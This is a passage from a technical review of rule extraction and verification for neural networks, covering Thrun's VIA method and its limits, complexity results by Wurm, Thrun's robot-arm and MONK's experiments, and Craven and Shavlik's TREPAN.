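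The backward phase is harder to repair. An activation between −0.1 and 0 means that the net input is either below about −1.5 or between about −0.25 and 0. One set of linear inequalities can't describe two separate ranges, so VIA would have to either analyse each range separately, which multiplies the number of cases with every such unit, or allow any net input up to 0, which is sound but loses information.

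Attention, the central operation of transformer models, doesn't fit the linear form. It combines information from different positions in a text using weights that the model calculates from each input, so the result contains products of activations, which are not linear.

One can enclose each product in linear bounds. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then xy is at least 0, at least x + y − 1, and at most the smaller of x and y. For x = y = 0.5, these bounds allow anything from 0 to 0.5, while the true product is 0.25. The test stays sound, but a large model contains many such products, and the slack in their bounds adds up.

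### Limits on the inputs

Thrun's default interval of [0, 1] suits inputs that lie in this range. For inputs such as temperature or income, someone has to choose the limits, and a proved rule covers only values within them.

Without limits on the input values, VIA is still sound but proves very little. If a rule does not constrain an input that can take any value, the net input of every unit connected to it can also take any value. The forward phase then leaves the activation interval at [0, 1] for a sigmoid unit and [0, ∞) for a ReLU unit.

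A box can also contain inputs that never occur. Networks often represent a colour by three inputs, exactly one of which is 1. If an output unit has a weight of −1 on each of these inputs and a bias of 1.5, its net input is 0.5 for every real colour. But the box also allows all three inputs to be 1, which gives a net input of −1.5. VIA therefore can't prove from the box alone that the net input is always positive, even though this is true for every real colour. VIA accepts linear conditions on the inputs, so adding the requirement that the three inputs sum to 1 solves the problem in this example. It can't use nonlinear restrictions exactly.

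### Exact arithmetic

Thrun's argument for soundness treats all quantities as real numbers. Computers instead use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round the result of each operation. This rounding affects both VIA's calculations and the network it analyses.

A linear programming solver might return a minimum that is slightly too high, or find no solution when a very small feasible region remains. Rounding in the sigmoid can cause a more serious error. In double precision, the usual format for scientific computing, σ(z) rounds to exactly 1 once z exceeds about 37. If a hidden unit's net input is always 40, the forward phase gives it the interval [1, 1]. Converting the lower bound of 1 back to a net input then gives plus infinity. No input can reach that bound, so a naive program would report a contradiction and accept whatever rule it was testing.

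The standard remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Here the lower bound becomes the largest floating-point number below 1, which corresponds to a net input of about 36.7, and the false contradiction disappears.

Rounding inside the network is a separate problem. Hwang and colleagues stress that theorems about networks with real numbers do not directly apply to the software people run. In floating-point arithmetic, the order of additions can change the result. In single precision, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 16,777,216, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two programs with identical weights can therefore give different outputs if they add in a different order, and close to the threshold they can give different classes.

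In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) assumes exact computation for this reason. He adds that extending such results to sigmoids first requires specifying whether the network computes the sigmoids exactly or approximately, and how much computation that takes.

For a small network with moderate weights, a safety margin is usually enough to handle rounding errors. One can assume that the output's net input is at most 0.001 instead of at most 0. A contradiction then proves slightly more than the rule requires, which leaves room for small errors in the calculation.

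### A valid rule that VIA can't prove

VIA can miss true rules even with exact arithmetic and sigmoid units. Thrun explains that it refines intervals too cautiously because linear programming analyses each layer of weights independently. Each layer passes on only one interval per unit, so if two hidden units always move in opposite directions, the next layer's inequalities don't include that relationship.

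The following network, constructed here to show the effect, has two inputs and four hidden units:

h1 = σ(4x1 − 2)

h2 = σ(2 − 4x1)

h3 = σ(4x2 − 2)

h4 = σ(2 − 4x2)

net_y = h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 + 0.1

For the sigmoid, σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1. So h1 + h2 and h3 + h4 each always equal 1, and the output's net input is 0.1 for every input. With a threshold of 0.5, the rule "any input, then class C" is valid.

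To test it on the square where both inputs lie in [0, 1], VIA assumes that the net input is at most 0. This is equivalent to

h3 + h4 ≥ h1 + h2 + 0.1

The forward phase gives all four hidden units the interval [0.119, 0.881]. These intervals allow h1 + h2 to be as low as 0.238 and h3 + h4 to be as high as 1.762, so the inequality is easy to satisfy. For example, it holds with h1 at the top of its interval if h2 is at the bottom and h3 and h4 are at the top. It also holds with h3 at the bottom if h1 and h2 are at the bottom and h4 is at the top.

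Every hidden unit can still reach both ends of its interval, so the backward phase changes nothing and the inputs keep their full range. Only the output's lower bound moves, from 0 to about 0.194, and after that no interval changes. VIA has found no contradiction, so it doesn't accept the rule.

The real pairs (h1, h2) all lie on a line segment, but at the second weight layer VIA considers the entire square around it, so almost every point it considers there is impossible. The outcome doesn't distinguish this case from a false rule, which can also leave all the intervals unchanged. Running the network on sample points could disprove the rule by finding an exception, but here every sample agrees with the rule, which doesn't prove it.

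### What splitting costs

Cutting the box into smaller pieces helps, because shorter intervals leave less room for impossible combinations. Over the whole range of x1, h1 rises by 0.762. Suppose one cuts x1 into eight slices so that h1 rises by 0.0952 in each. The slices are about 0.175 wide at the edges and 0.096 in the middle, where the sigmoid is steepest. x2 does not need to be cut.

Within a slice, h2 falls by as much as h1 rises, so the intervals allow h1 + h2 to be no lower than 1 − 0.0952 = 0.9048. The assumption now requires h3 + h4 to be at least 1.0048. Since h4 is at most 0.8808, h3 must be at least 0.1240, slightly more than its previous lower bound of 0.1192. The lower bound of h4 rises in the same way.

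In the next sweep, through the first weight layer, the higher minimum for h4 lowers the maximum for x2, which in turn lowers the maximum for h3. The interval of h3 shrinks by 0.0048 at each end, and the process repeats. In the 70th sweep, the length of the h3 interval falls below 0.1. From then on the intervals of h1 and h2 shrink too, and the contradiction appears in the 73rd sweep. All eight slices behave identically.

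The number of slices has a large effect on the work:

| Slices of x1 | Rise of h1 in each slice | Sweeps per slice | Sweeps in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.109 | no contradiction | – |
| 8 | 0.095 | 73 | 584 |
| 9 | 0.085 | 25 | 225 |
| 16 | 0.048 | 8 | 128 |

With seven slices, h1 rises by more than 0.1 in each slice, and the intervals of h3 and h4 never start to shrink. Eight slices are just enough, so the proof progresses slowly. Each full sweep of this network requires solving 22 linear programmes, so the whole proof requires nearly 13,000 with eight slices and fewer than 3,000 with sixteen.

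Gallant's forward test has to split both inputs. It accepts a cell only if the rises of h1 and h3 within it add up to less than 0.1. With the same number of slices in each direction, this takes a 16 by 16 grid, or 256 cells. VIA needs far fewer pieces, but the forward test uses only a few multiplications per cell and is almost certainly faster on this network.

More computation is needed as the margin shrinks or the number of inputs grows. If the constant in the output is 0.01 instead of 0.1, VIA needs at least 77 slices, and the forward test needs a grid of 153 by 153, or 23,409 cells. For a network with ten inputs, 16 slices per input would make more than a trillion cells.

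Enough splitting always proves the rule if the output's net input stays above the threshold by some fixed amount throughout the box, because the intervals shrink along with the cells. VIA would find the contradiction without splitting if the second weight layer's constraints included h1 + h2 = 1 and h3 + h4 = 1. Some more recent verification methods pass linear relations from layer to layer.

Thrun suggested replacing linear programming with a nonlinear method that considers several weight layers together, but warned that efficient methods of this kind might produce rules that do not describe the network accurately. For example, a search for the lowest possible output may stop at a point that is lowest only among its neighbours. The reported minimum is then too high, and the test may accept a rule that has exceptions.

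Thrun considered VIA promising for deep networks because its rules are exact whatever the network's size, while the errors of approximate methods can accumulate from layer to layer. But VIA also loses information about how units are related, and that loss can grow with each layer, so a deeper network may have more valid rules that VIA can't confirm.

### The limits of interval arithmetic

Another approach could be to look for networks that are easy to test, rather than to improve the test. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, examined how far this can go with the forward calculation alone. They started from a gap in accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Ordinary networks classified more than 95% of the images correctly, but the best networks with guarantees against small changes to the pixels reached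 only about 60% when an image counted as correct only if the guarantee held for it.

Their main theorem covers ReLU networks of any shape and needs only three points on a line. For each network, there is some interval around one of the points that the network could correctly assign to a single class, but interval arithmetic fails to prove that it does. A network with one hidden layer can classify all such intervals correctly, but interval arithmetic cannot prove this for all of them.

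A network with output 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, illustrates the problem. The output is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside, so it separates the point 0 from the points −2 and 2. For x in [−0.9, 0.9], the output's true minimum is 0.1. But each ReLU ranges from 0 to 0.9, and the forward calculation subtracts both maxima and gets a lower bound of −0.8.

VIA handles this network correctly. If the output is at most 0, the two activations must add up to at least 1. Neither can exceed 0.9, so both must be at least 0.1. The first activation then requires x to be at least 0.1 and the second requires x to be at most −0.1, a contradiction. The same reasoning works for every closed interval strictly between −1 and 1, and intervals outside that range are easy to handle. The three-point theorem therefore limits Gallant's test but not VIA.

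Mirman and colleagues proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. They placed points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating classes, and asked for a proof that the network gives each point's class to every input within a distance α of it. No such network allows this proof for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, where the brackets mean rounding up. For α = 0.5 the limit starts at nine points, even though half of the line between neighbouring points lies outside both intervals.

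According to Hwang and colleagues, earlier work had shown that for any continuous function, one can construct an approximating network whose interval bounds come as close as desired to the function's true range on every box. This doesn't contradict the three-point theorem, because the function is close to the threshold near the border between two classes, and for any fixed network even a small error in the bounds eventually matters there.

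Hwang and colleagues proved a stronger result for floating-point networks, which work with finitely many numbers. For any target function, some such network matches it, after rounding, and has exact interval bounds. But all these theorems only show that suitable networks exist. Rule extraction starts with an already trained network, which may not be one of them.

### How hard an exact test is

A sound and complete test would have to find every exception to a rule for a given network or prove that there is none. Wurm showed that this problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks.

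The class co-NP contains yes-or-no problems where every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Here the answer is "no" when the rule has an exception. A co-NP-complete problem is in co-NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. If any co-NP-complete problem had a polynomial-time algorithm, P would equal NP, which most researchers do not expect.

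Wurm's result for ReLU networks covers four kinds of rules:

- Propositional rules, which combine intervals for individual inputs and outputs. Thrun's box rules are a simple case.
- Oblique rules, which also allow linear inequalities.
- m-of-n rules.
- Monotonicity rules, which state that the class stays the same when the input changes in certain directions. Wurm uses them as a precise version of fuzzy rules such as "if x is big, the output is big".

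Wurm obtained matching results for propositional, m-of-n and monotonicity rules in Boolean networks, whose units are on or off and whose weights are −1, 0 or 1. He knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, although Thrun's method had been verifying them since 1993.

The proof translates a logic problem, 3SAT, into a question about a network. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Wurm's network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable:

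1. Two hidden values represent each variable. One is positive if the input is above 0.5 and the other if it is below, so they are never both positive.
2. For each clause, the network adds the three relevant values and caps the sum at 1.
3. The output reaches 1 only if every clause has the value 1.

The rule "if all inputs lie in [0, 1], then the output is below 1" is therefore valid exactly when no choice satisfies the formula. Its condition is a single box and its conclusion is a single threshold, so even the simplest rules that VIA tests are hard to check exactly.

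Unless P equals NP, any sound test that always runs in polynomial time must miss some valid rules on ReLU networks. This includes VIA if it is stopped after, say, 100 sweeps, because it then solves only a modest number of linear programmes, each solvable in polynomial time. Wurm doesn't settle the question for sigmoid networks, but a steep sigmoid behaves almost like a step function, so there is little reason to expect the problem to be easier for them.

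An exact test can build on Wurm's argument that the problem is in co-NP. For a fixed pattern of which ReLU units have a positive net input, the entire network is linear. If the rule is a box rule with a single threshold, one linear program across all layers then determines whether an exception with that pattern exists. Four hidden units have at most 16 patterns, but 50 can have more than 10^15. A practical implementation can rule out many patterns early.

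Wurm also studied whole sets of rules. He calls a set consistent if some network could satisfy all of its rules, and exhaustive if the rules leave at most one possible output for each input. Checking either property is co-NP-hard for propositional, oblique and m-of-n rules. Sets of monotonicity rules are always consistent, because any constant function satisfies them, and never exhaustive, because there are many constant functions.

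Rules proved by VIA are consistent with each other because they all hold for the same network, but for almost any network they cannot be exhaustive. Wurm proved that a finite set of propositional, oblique and m-of-n rules can determine a ReLU network's exact outputs only if the network computes a constant. This is less of a limitation for classification, where the rules need to give only the class.

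Finding good rules is hard, as is checking them. Zhou reports that Golea presented a result at a 1996 workshop showing that, in many cases, extracting rules from a trained network and extracting them directly from the data are both NP-hard.

None of these results determines how quickly the running time must grow. For that, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes as the claim that satisfiability problems take exponential time in the worst case. Wurm's construction turns a formula with n variables into a network with n inputs, so under the hypothesis every exact rule test would have needed time exponential in the number of inputs for some networks.

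In October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation of the hypothesis by one of its AI models, with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the Lean version states the intended result correctly, though for a weaker bound. With the hypothesis false, as Cook puts it, running-time bounds that assumed it lose their support. The co-NP-hardness results stand because their proofs don't use it. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, notes that the refutation does not establish that P equals NP.

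It also doesn't make exact rule tests faster in practice. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search when a formula has fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula larger than that.

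## Building rule sets: the robot arm and MONK's experiments

VIA tests rules but doesn't generate them, so to describe a whole network, Thrun also needed a way to choose which boxes to test. In the conference paper, Thrun describes two searches. One starts from a single input and enlarges it into a box, and the other starts from the entire input space and cuts it into pieces.

### Growing a box around an example

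The first search starts with any input, taken from the training data or chosen at random, and the class C that the network gives it. The initial box contains only this input, so its intervals have zero width. VIA always confirms the class of this box because the forward phase just computes the network's output. The search then widens the box in small steps and runs VIA after each one. In Zilke's summary of the 1993 technical report, each step widens the interval of one randomly chosen input variable and restores the old interval if the test fails.

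```
rules = empty list
repeat until there are enough rules:
    x = a random input that no rule in the list covers
    C = the class the network gives to x
    box = the single point x
    repeat until every attempt to widen the box fails:
        wider = box with one randomly chosen interval widened
        if VIA proves "if the input is in wider, then C":
            box = wider
    add "if the input is in box, then C" to rules
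```

Every rule in the list is valid, even if the program stops early. But a rule's coverage depends partly on luck, because widening one interval can limit how far another can be widened.

The XOR network from the earlier example shows this. Its output is true when x1 + x2 lies between about 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose the search starts at (0.5, 0.5) and moves one end of an interval by 0.1 at a time. If it widens both intervals evenly, it reaches the box from that example, with both inputs in [0.3, 0.7]. Any further step would include points whose sum is 0.5 or 1.5, where the output is false.

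If the search instead widens x1 as far as it can, it ends with x1 in [0.1, 0.9] and x2 still at 0.5. This rule is also valid and impossible to widen in steps of 0.1, but its box is a line segment with no area. Random choices make this result unlikely, though they don't guarantee a large box.

### Splitting the most general rule

The second search starts with the two most general rules, "everything is in C" and "nothing is in C". If VIA proves one of them, the search is over. Otherwise it divides the box into parts that don't overlap and repeats the test on each part. Thrun's version keeps a list of unproved rules and removes a rule together with its opposite once VIA has proved either of them. The following version is equivalent but keeps a list of boxes:

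```
open = list containing the whole input space
rules = empty list
while open is not empty:
    remove a box from open
    if VIA proves "if the input is in box, then C":
        add this rule to rules
    else if VIA proves "if the input is in box, then not C":
        add this rule to rules
    else:
        cut box into parts that do not overlap
        add the parts to open
```

With true-or-false inputs, this search always finishes and covers every input, because in the worst case it cuts the space down to single inputs, which VIA can decide. With real-valued inputs, it may never finish. A box that contains inputs of both classes fails both tests, and after a cut, at least one of the new boxes usually contains both classes again. A program therefore needs a minimum box size and has to leave boxes of that size undecided if they still fail both tests.

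Thrun also suggested getting candidate rules without either search, by training a decision tree on the same data as the network and testing the tree's rules with VIA. A decision tree classifies an example by a series of questions about single inputs, such as whether the temperature is above 38 degrees, so each complete path through the tree describes a box and a class. Because the tree is built without using the network, some of its rules may be false for the network, but VIA would not accept those.

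The conference paper reports no experiment with this idea. Three decades later, Wurm gives a similar reason for studying rule checks: many extraction methods rely on randomness and approximation, so a separate check of their rules could be useful.

### The robot arm

Thrun's main experiment used the first search on a network that modelled a Mitsubishi RV-M1, a robot arm with five joints. From the joint angles, the network predicted the position of the arm's tip in three coordinates and the angle of its gripper to the table. The arm stood on this table, which took up part of the space within its reach, so some combinations of angles would drive the tip into the table and damage the robot. Thrun called a combination safe if the height of the tip was zero or more, and unsafe otherwise. The rules were meant to describe both classes.

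He trained the network on 8,192 examples and described it as a considerably accurate model of the arm, but gave no error rate. The rules are proved only for the network, so if it places the tip slightly too high for some angles, the real arm can hit the table in a position that a rule classifies as safe.

The search generated random joint positions and grew a new rule whenever no earlier rule covered one. The first two columns of percentages below are Thrun's averages, measured by volume in the space of joint angles. The last two columns follow from them by arithmetic:

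| Rules | Average coverage of one rule | Covered by at least one rule | Coverages of all rules added up | Rules per covered point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% | 98% | 3.2 |
| First 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% | 259% | 5.4 |
| First 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% | 1,200% | 19 |
| First 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% | 3,350% | 40 |

The rules overlap heavily. Ten rules that each cover 9.79% of the space could together cover almost all of it, but they cover less than a third. Only the starting point of a new rule has to lie outside the earlier rules, so as its box grows, it can spread into space they already cover.

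The overlap gets worse as the search continues. The last 9,000 rules each cover 0.24% of the space on average, but only about 0.0025% that no earlier rule covered. About 99% of a late rule's volume is therefore redundant. The overlaps don't cause contradictions, since all the rules are true of the same network, but they make the list much longer. A program could delete every rule whose box lies entirely inside other boxes. The paper doesn't report how many rules would remain.

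Thrun observed that the search found large boxes near the centre of a class and small ones where the tip was close to the table. He added that no finite number of rules would cover the whole space, because the boundary between the classes is highly nonlinear. Even a straight boundary causes this problem for boxes if it is slanted.

The diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 cuts it into two triangles. The largest box that fits into one triangle is a square with sides of 0.5, which fills half of the triangle. Two smaller triangles remain, and the largest box in each again fills half of it. With 1, 3, 7 and 15 boxes, the uncovered share of the original triangle is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. This share never reaches zero, and each halving requires about twice as many boxes in total.

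The number of boxes needed rises faster when there are more inputs. The uncovered space is a thin layer along the boundary, and halving its thickness means halving the size of the boxes in every direction along the boundary. With d inputs, this takes roughly 2^(d−1) times as many boxes, or 4 times as many for three inputs and 16 times as many for five.

In Thrun's table, going from 1,000 to 10,000 rules reduces the uncovered share of the space from 38.4% to 15.6%. At that rate, halving the uncovered share takes about six times as many rules, and covering 99% of the space would take roughly ten million. This extrapolates from only two rows of the table, but it suggests that running the same search for longer would not have produced a nearly complete description.

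### A rule with two conditions

Some of the individual rules are short. Thrun gives one that grew from the joint angles 30°, 80°, 20°, 60° and −20°:

If a2 ≤ 90.5° and a3 ≤ 27.3°, then safe.

Here a2 and a3 are the angles of the second and third joints. A five-dimensional box has ten bounds, and the search widened this one until eight had no effect. The rule covers 17.1% of the space of joint angles, well above the 9.79% average for the first ten rules, although Thrun writes that he frequently found rules this general.

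The rule also makes physical sense in one respect. The first joint turns the whole arm on its base without changing the height of its tip, so a description of safe positions shouldn't need that joint's angle. The search removed both bounds on the angle, using no information about the arm's geometry except what the network had learned.

A reader can understand this rule quickly, but Thrun did not test whether people could use a set of such rules to predict the network's answers. He also did not run any other extraction method on the network, so the coverage figures can't show whether VIA did better or worse than the alternatives of the time. A fair comparison would have had to count the mistakes of methods that accept false rules.

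### Two inconsistencies in the paper

Thrun writes that on average as few as 11 rules cover more than half of the input space, but his table contradicts this. In the table, 10 rules cover 30.2%, so the eleventh would have to add about 20 percentage points. Even 100 rules cover only 47.8%, so covering half the space takes somewhat more than 100, and the number 11 may be missing a digit. It could also refer to the best 11 rules from a longer list, but the paper doesn't mention such a selection. The table is the safer source because its figures are consistent with each other.

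The paper also describes the network as having four inputs, five hidden units and four outputs, although the arm has five joints. "Four" inputs is probably a slip, because the paper elsewhere refers to a five-dimensional space of joint angles, and the example rule starts with ten bounds, two for each of five inputs. The difference hardly affects the amount of computation, since a full sweep takes 38 linear programmes with five inputs and 36 with four.

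### The MONK's problems

Thrun also tested VIA on three small artificial problems he had helped create. After a summer school at a Belgian priory, Thrun, Bala and colleagues compared more than twenty learning programs on these problems in *The MONK's Problems* (1991). The problems concern imaginary robots with six attributes: head shape (3 possible values), body shape (3), whether the robot is smiling (2), what it is holding (3), jacket colour (4) and whether it wears a tie (2). This makes 432 different robots.

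Each problem defines a class of robots, and the learning programs saw only some of the 432 robots with their correct classes. In the third problem, 5% of the training examples had the wrong class on purpose. The scores are the shares of all 432 robots that Thrun's networks classified correctly:

| Problem | A robot belongs to the class if | Training examples | Network | Network with weight decay |
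|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | its head and body have the same shape, or its jacket is red | 124 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | exactly two of its six attributes have their first value | 169 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | its jacket is green and it holds a sword, or its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal | 122 | 93.1% | 97.2% |

(Weight decay is a training technique that keeps weights small.)

The MONK's problems are useful for testing rule extraction because the definition of each target class is known. On the first two, the networks classified every possible robot correctly, so a rule about real robots is valid for the network exactly when it is valid for the class. A successful extraction should recover the original definition.

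The conference paper reports in a single sentence that VIA extracted compact target concepts from networks with the weights published in 1991. The sentence doesn't specify which problems Thrun means, how many rules he obtained, what form they had or how long the search took. He refers readers to the technical report for details.

Compact rule sets for the MONK's problems can be derived from their definitions. Problem 1 needs four conjunctive rules for the class: one for a red jacket, and one for each of the three shapes that the head and body can share. Problem 3 needs two. Problem 2 needs 15, one for each pair of attributes that could have their first value, and each rule must mention all six attributes.

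Splitting produces more rules than this because its parts can't overlap. Suppose the search cuts problem 1 by jacket colour, then head shape, then body shape, and VIA proves a rule for every box that lies entirely in one class. The class then needs one rule for red jackets and three for each of the other three colours, which makes ten rules instead of four. Its complement needs another 18. Thrun notes that with discrete inputs the search can work breadth-first through a graph of rules, in which several general rules may lead to the same specific one. Such a search can test "head and body both round" without first fixing the jacket colour, and so can find the four overlapping rules.

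Problem 2 would also have been a hard case for taking candidate rules from a decision tree. Thrun and colleagues report that ID3, a standard tree-learning program, classified 67.9% of the robots correctly. Only 142 of the 432 robots belong to the class, so always answering "no" would have scored 67.1%. A tree this inaccurate would have proposed many rules that do not hold for the network. VIA would have rejected them, leaving the user with few rules for the class itself.

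VIA can also test linear conditions, so one might try to replace the 15 rules with a single one. If each attribute value has its own input, "exactly two attributes have their first value" means that the six inputs for first values add up to 2. But this condition also allows each of the six to be 1/3, which doesn't correspond to any robot, and if the network outputs "no" for such inputs, VIA can't prove the rule.

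On problem 3, the network with weight decay misclassified 12 robots. A correct set of rules for this network would have to reproduce those mistakes, so it would differ from the official definition. A classifier that learned only the second half of the definition would also misclassify 12 robots, namely those with a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the network misclassified the same ones.

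One can run the network on all 432 robots in the MONK's problems, so these problems don't show that a method as elaborate as VIA is necessary. The robot arm is the more demanding test because its joint angles are continuous.

### Thrun's own assessment

Thrun named three limitations of his method: its speed, the kinds of rules it can express, and its reliance on linear programming.

The search runs many tests for each rule, which multiplies the computation. Each sweep solves 38 linear programmes. If growing one rule for the arm takes 100 tests, and each test takes one sweep, then one rule requires 3,800 linear programmes and 10,000 rules require 38 million. The conference paper gives no running times.

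Thrun warned that searching without knowledge of the problem could take a very long time, and he pointed to a more efficient search by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik that could use VIA as its test. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe the same difficulty for search-based extraction in general. They mention methods that first simplify the network to make extraction easier. But rules proved for a simplified network may not hold for the original.

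The rule language allowed only if-then rules with linear conditions. In problem 1, "the head and body have the same shape" therefore needs three conjunctive rules, one per shape. For the arm, a formula for the height of the tip would naturally describe the safe positions, but it contains sines and cosines of the joint angles, which linear conditions can only approximate piece by piece. Thrun considered a more powerful language clearly desirable.

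Linear programming can cause VIA to miss valid rules, so some boxes in the arm experiment may have stopped growing before they reached the class boundary. Part of the 15.6% that remained uncovered could be due to VIA rather than the shape of the boundary, but Thrun did not measure how much.

Thrun doubted that any technique could turn arbitrary networks into rule sets that were both accurate and compact, and he called neural networks "their own best description". His experiment supports this doubt. The network has five inputs, five hidden units and four outputs, with 54 weights and biases in total, but the 10,000 rules extracted from it have up to ten bounds each and still leave almost a sixth of the input space undescribed.

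## Learning a decision tree from the network's answers, 1994–1996

VIA gave Thrun a reliable test, but he still had to search for rules worth testing, and each rule took many tests. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (1994), Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin–Madison avoided most of this search by treating extraction as a problem of learning from examples.

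A learning program usually has only a fixed set of labeled examples. In rule extraction, the program learns the function the network computes, so it can make up any input and run the network once to classify it. Learning theorists call such a source of answers an oracle. The network misclassifies some inputs, but the program treats all its answers as correct because the task is to describe the network.

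### Questions about whole regions

The 1994 method learned conjunctive and m-of-n rules from training examples and further questions to the network. Craven later explained that these questions were subset queries, which test whether every input in a specified region of the input space belongs to a given class. This is the same as testing whether a rule is valid.

With subset queries, a program can turn one example into a general rule by dropping its conditions one at a time. Take Craven's five-input network, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9, and start from the input where x1 to x4 are true and x5 is false. The network's output for this input is true. The program tries to drop each condition in turn and restores it if the lowest possible net input is no longer positive:

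| Condition dropped | Conditions left | Lowest net input | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2, x3, x4, not x5 | −1 | restore x1 |
| x2 | x1, x3, x4, not x5 | 1 | leave x2 out |
| x3 | x1, x4, not x5 | −3 | restore x3 |
| x4 | x1, x3, not x5 | 1 | leave x4 out |
| not x5 | x1, x3 | −3 | restore not x5 |

The result is "x1 and x3 and not x5", one of the network's three maximally general rules. Finding it took five queries, one per input, although there are 243 possible conjunctive conditions. With 20 inputs, it would take 20 queries, although there would be about 3.5 billion possible conditions. Taking the inputs in a different order or starting from a different example can lead to one of the other rules.

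Craven and Shavlik compared their method with conventional search-based extraction and found theirs more efficient.

In a network without hidden layers, answering a subset query only requires adding up the ends of intervals, as in the table. Hidden layers make this much harder, but VIA could help. Thrun wrote that the new search could be used together with VIA, and Craven named VIA as a possible way to answer subset queries. The program would then drop a condition only if VIA proved the wider rule. Every resulting rule would still be valid, but whenever VIA failed to confirm a true rule, the program would restore an unneeded condition, making the final rule narrower than necessary.

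### TREPAN

Craven dropped subset queries in his next program, TREPAN, and used only membership queries, which ask for the class of one complete input. These take less computation to answer and work with almost any classifier. He also noted that the available methods for answering subset queries, including VIA, might confirm only over-specific rules. TREPAN stands for "trees parroting networks", though Craven admits that he chose the name mainly for the metaphor of trepanning, which is drilling a hole in the skull.

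Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN at the 1995 NIPS conference in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, and Craven's thesis describes a slightly later version. TREPAN produces a decision tree, which assigns a class to every input, instead of a list of rules. Craven points out that with methods like Thrun's, inputs that no rule covers become harder to find as the list grows.

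In outline, the program works like this:

```
label every training example with the network's answer
tree = a single leaf
queue = that leaf
while queue is not empty and the tree is below its size limit:
    N = the leaf in queue with the highest score
    draw extra inputs that reach N until there are enough
    find a good m-of-n test for the inputs at N
    replace N by this test, with a new leaf for each outcome
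    for each new leaf:
        if it almost certainly contains only one class:
            leave it as it is
        else:
            add it to queue
```

**Choosing which leaf to expand.** For each leaf N, TREPAN estimates two quantities: reach(N), the share of inputs that arrive there, and fidelity(N), the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. The leaf's score combines them:

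score(N) = reach(N) · (1 − fidelity(N))

TREPAN scores each leaf by the share of all inputs that reach it and get an answer different from the network's. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs with a fidelity of 95% scores 0.02, and one that receives 10% with a fidelity of 70% scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands the smaller leaf first. If the user stops the program early, it has already expanded the leaves that appeared to need it most.

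Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of data as they go deeper, because every test divides the examples. With 303 examples and evenly balanced tests, each node has about 19 left after four levels. TREPAN adds made-up inputs until each node has a fixed minimum number of examples (1,000 in the conference experiments and 10,000 in the thesis), and it labels the added inputs by running the network. These inputs must satisfy every test on the path from the top of the tree to the node.

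TREPAN draws these inputs from a model of the training data, rather than uniformly, so that the tree will be most accurate where real cases are common. For a feature with a few possible values, the model uses the frequency of each value. For a continuous feature, it centres a small bell curve on each training value and averages the curves.

The model treats each feature separately, so it ignores relationships between features. In medical data, for example, it could produce a pregnant male patient. The thesis version reduces this problem by fitting a new model at a node when the training examples there differ significantly from those higher in the tree. The new model then reflects how the tests on the path to that node have already separated the examples.

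**Finding an m-of-n test.** TREPAN begins with the best test on a single feature. It then adds further conditions, either keeping m the same or raising it by one, as long as the test improves. The thesis version measures improvement by information gain:

gain = info(S) − Σ_i (|S_i| / |S|) · info(S_i), with info(S) = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c

Here S is the set of inputs at the node, S_i is the part of S with the i-th outcome of the test, and p_c is the share of class c. The quantity info(S) is 0 if all inputs belong to one class and 1 if two classes are equally common. (The conference version uses a variant called the gain ratio.)

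In the five-input network, suppose that the tree has already split on x1. Of the 16 inputs with x1 true, the network gives 8 the class "true", so info(S) is 1. The search can then proceed as follows:

| Test | Gain |
|---|---|
| x2 | 0.19 |
| at least 2 of x2, x3 | 0.31 |
| at least 2 of x2, x3, not x5 | 1.00 |

The last test separates the classes perfectly, so a tree with two tests reproduces the network exactly, while a tree that tests only one feature at a time needs six tests.

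TREPAN does not use the same feature in two m-of-n tests on one path. Without this restriction, it might have to solve a hard satisfiability problem to generate an input that reaches a node.

**Stopping.** A node remains a leaf if all the inputs drawn there have the same class and there are enough of them. Craven derives the required number from a standard confidence interval for a proportion:

m = z² (1 − ε) / ε

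Here ε is the share of exceptions the user will tolerate, and z depends on the confidence level. The conference experiments set ε to 0.05 and allowed a 5% chance of error. These settings give z = 1.645 and require 52 inputs.

The user also limits the number of tests in the whole tree. The thesis version can set aside some of the data, use it to measure the tree's fidelity after each expansion, and return the tree with the highest fidelity. Finally, it merges any branches whose leaves all have the same class.

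### Four data sets

The conference paper used four classification problems:

- predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes (435 examples, 15 features)
- diagnosing heart disease (303 examples, 13 features)
- recognising promoters, stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins (468 examples, 57 features)
- recognising DNA that codes for proteins (20,000 examples, 64 features)

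Craven and Shavlik made the voting problem harder by removing one feature, a vote on physicians' fees. The networks had at most one hidden layer of up to 40 units, and TREPAN's trees could contain up to 15 tests.

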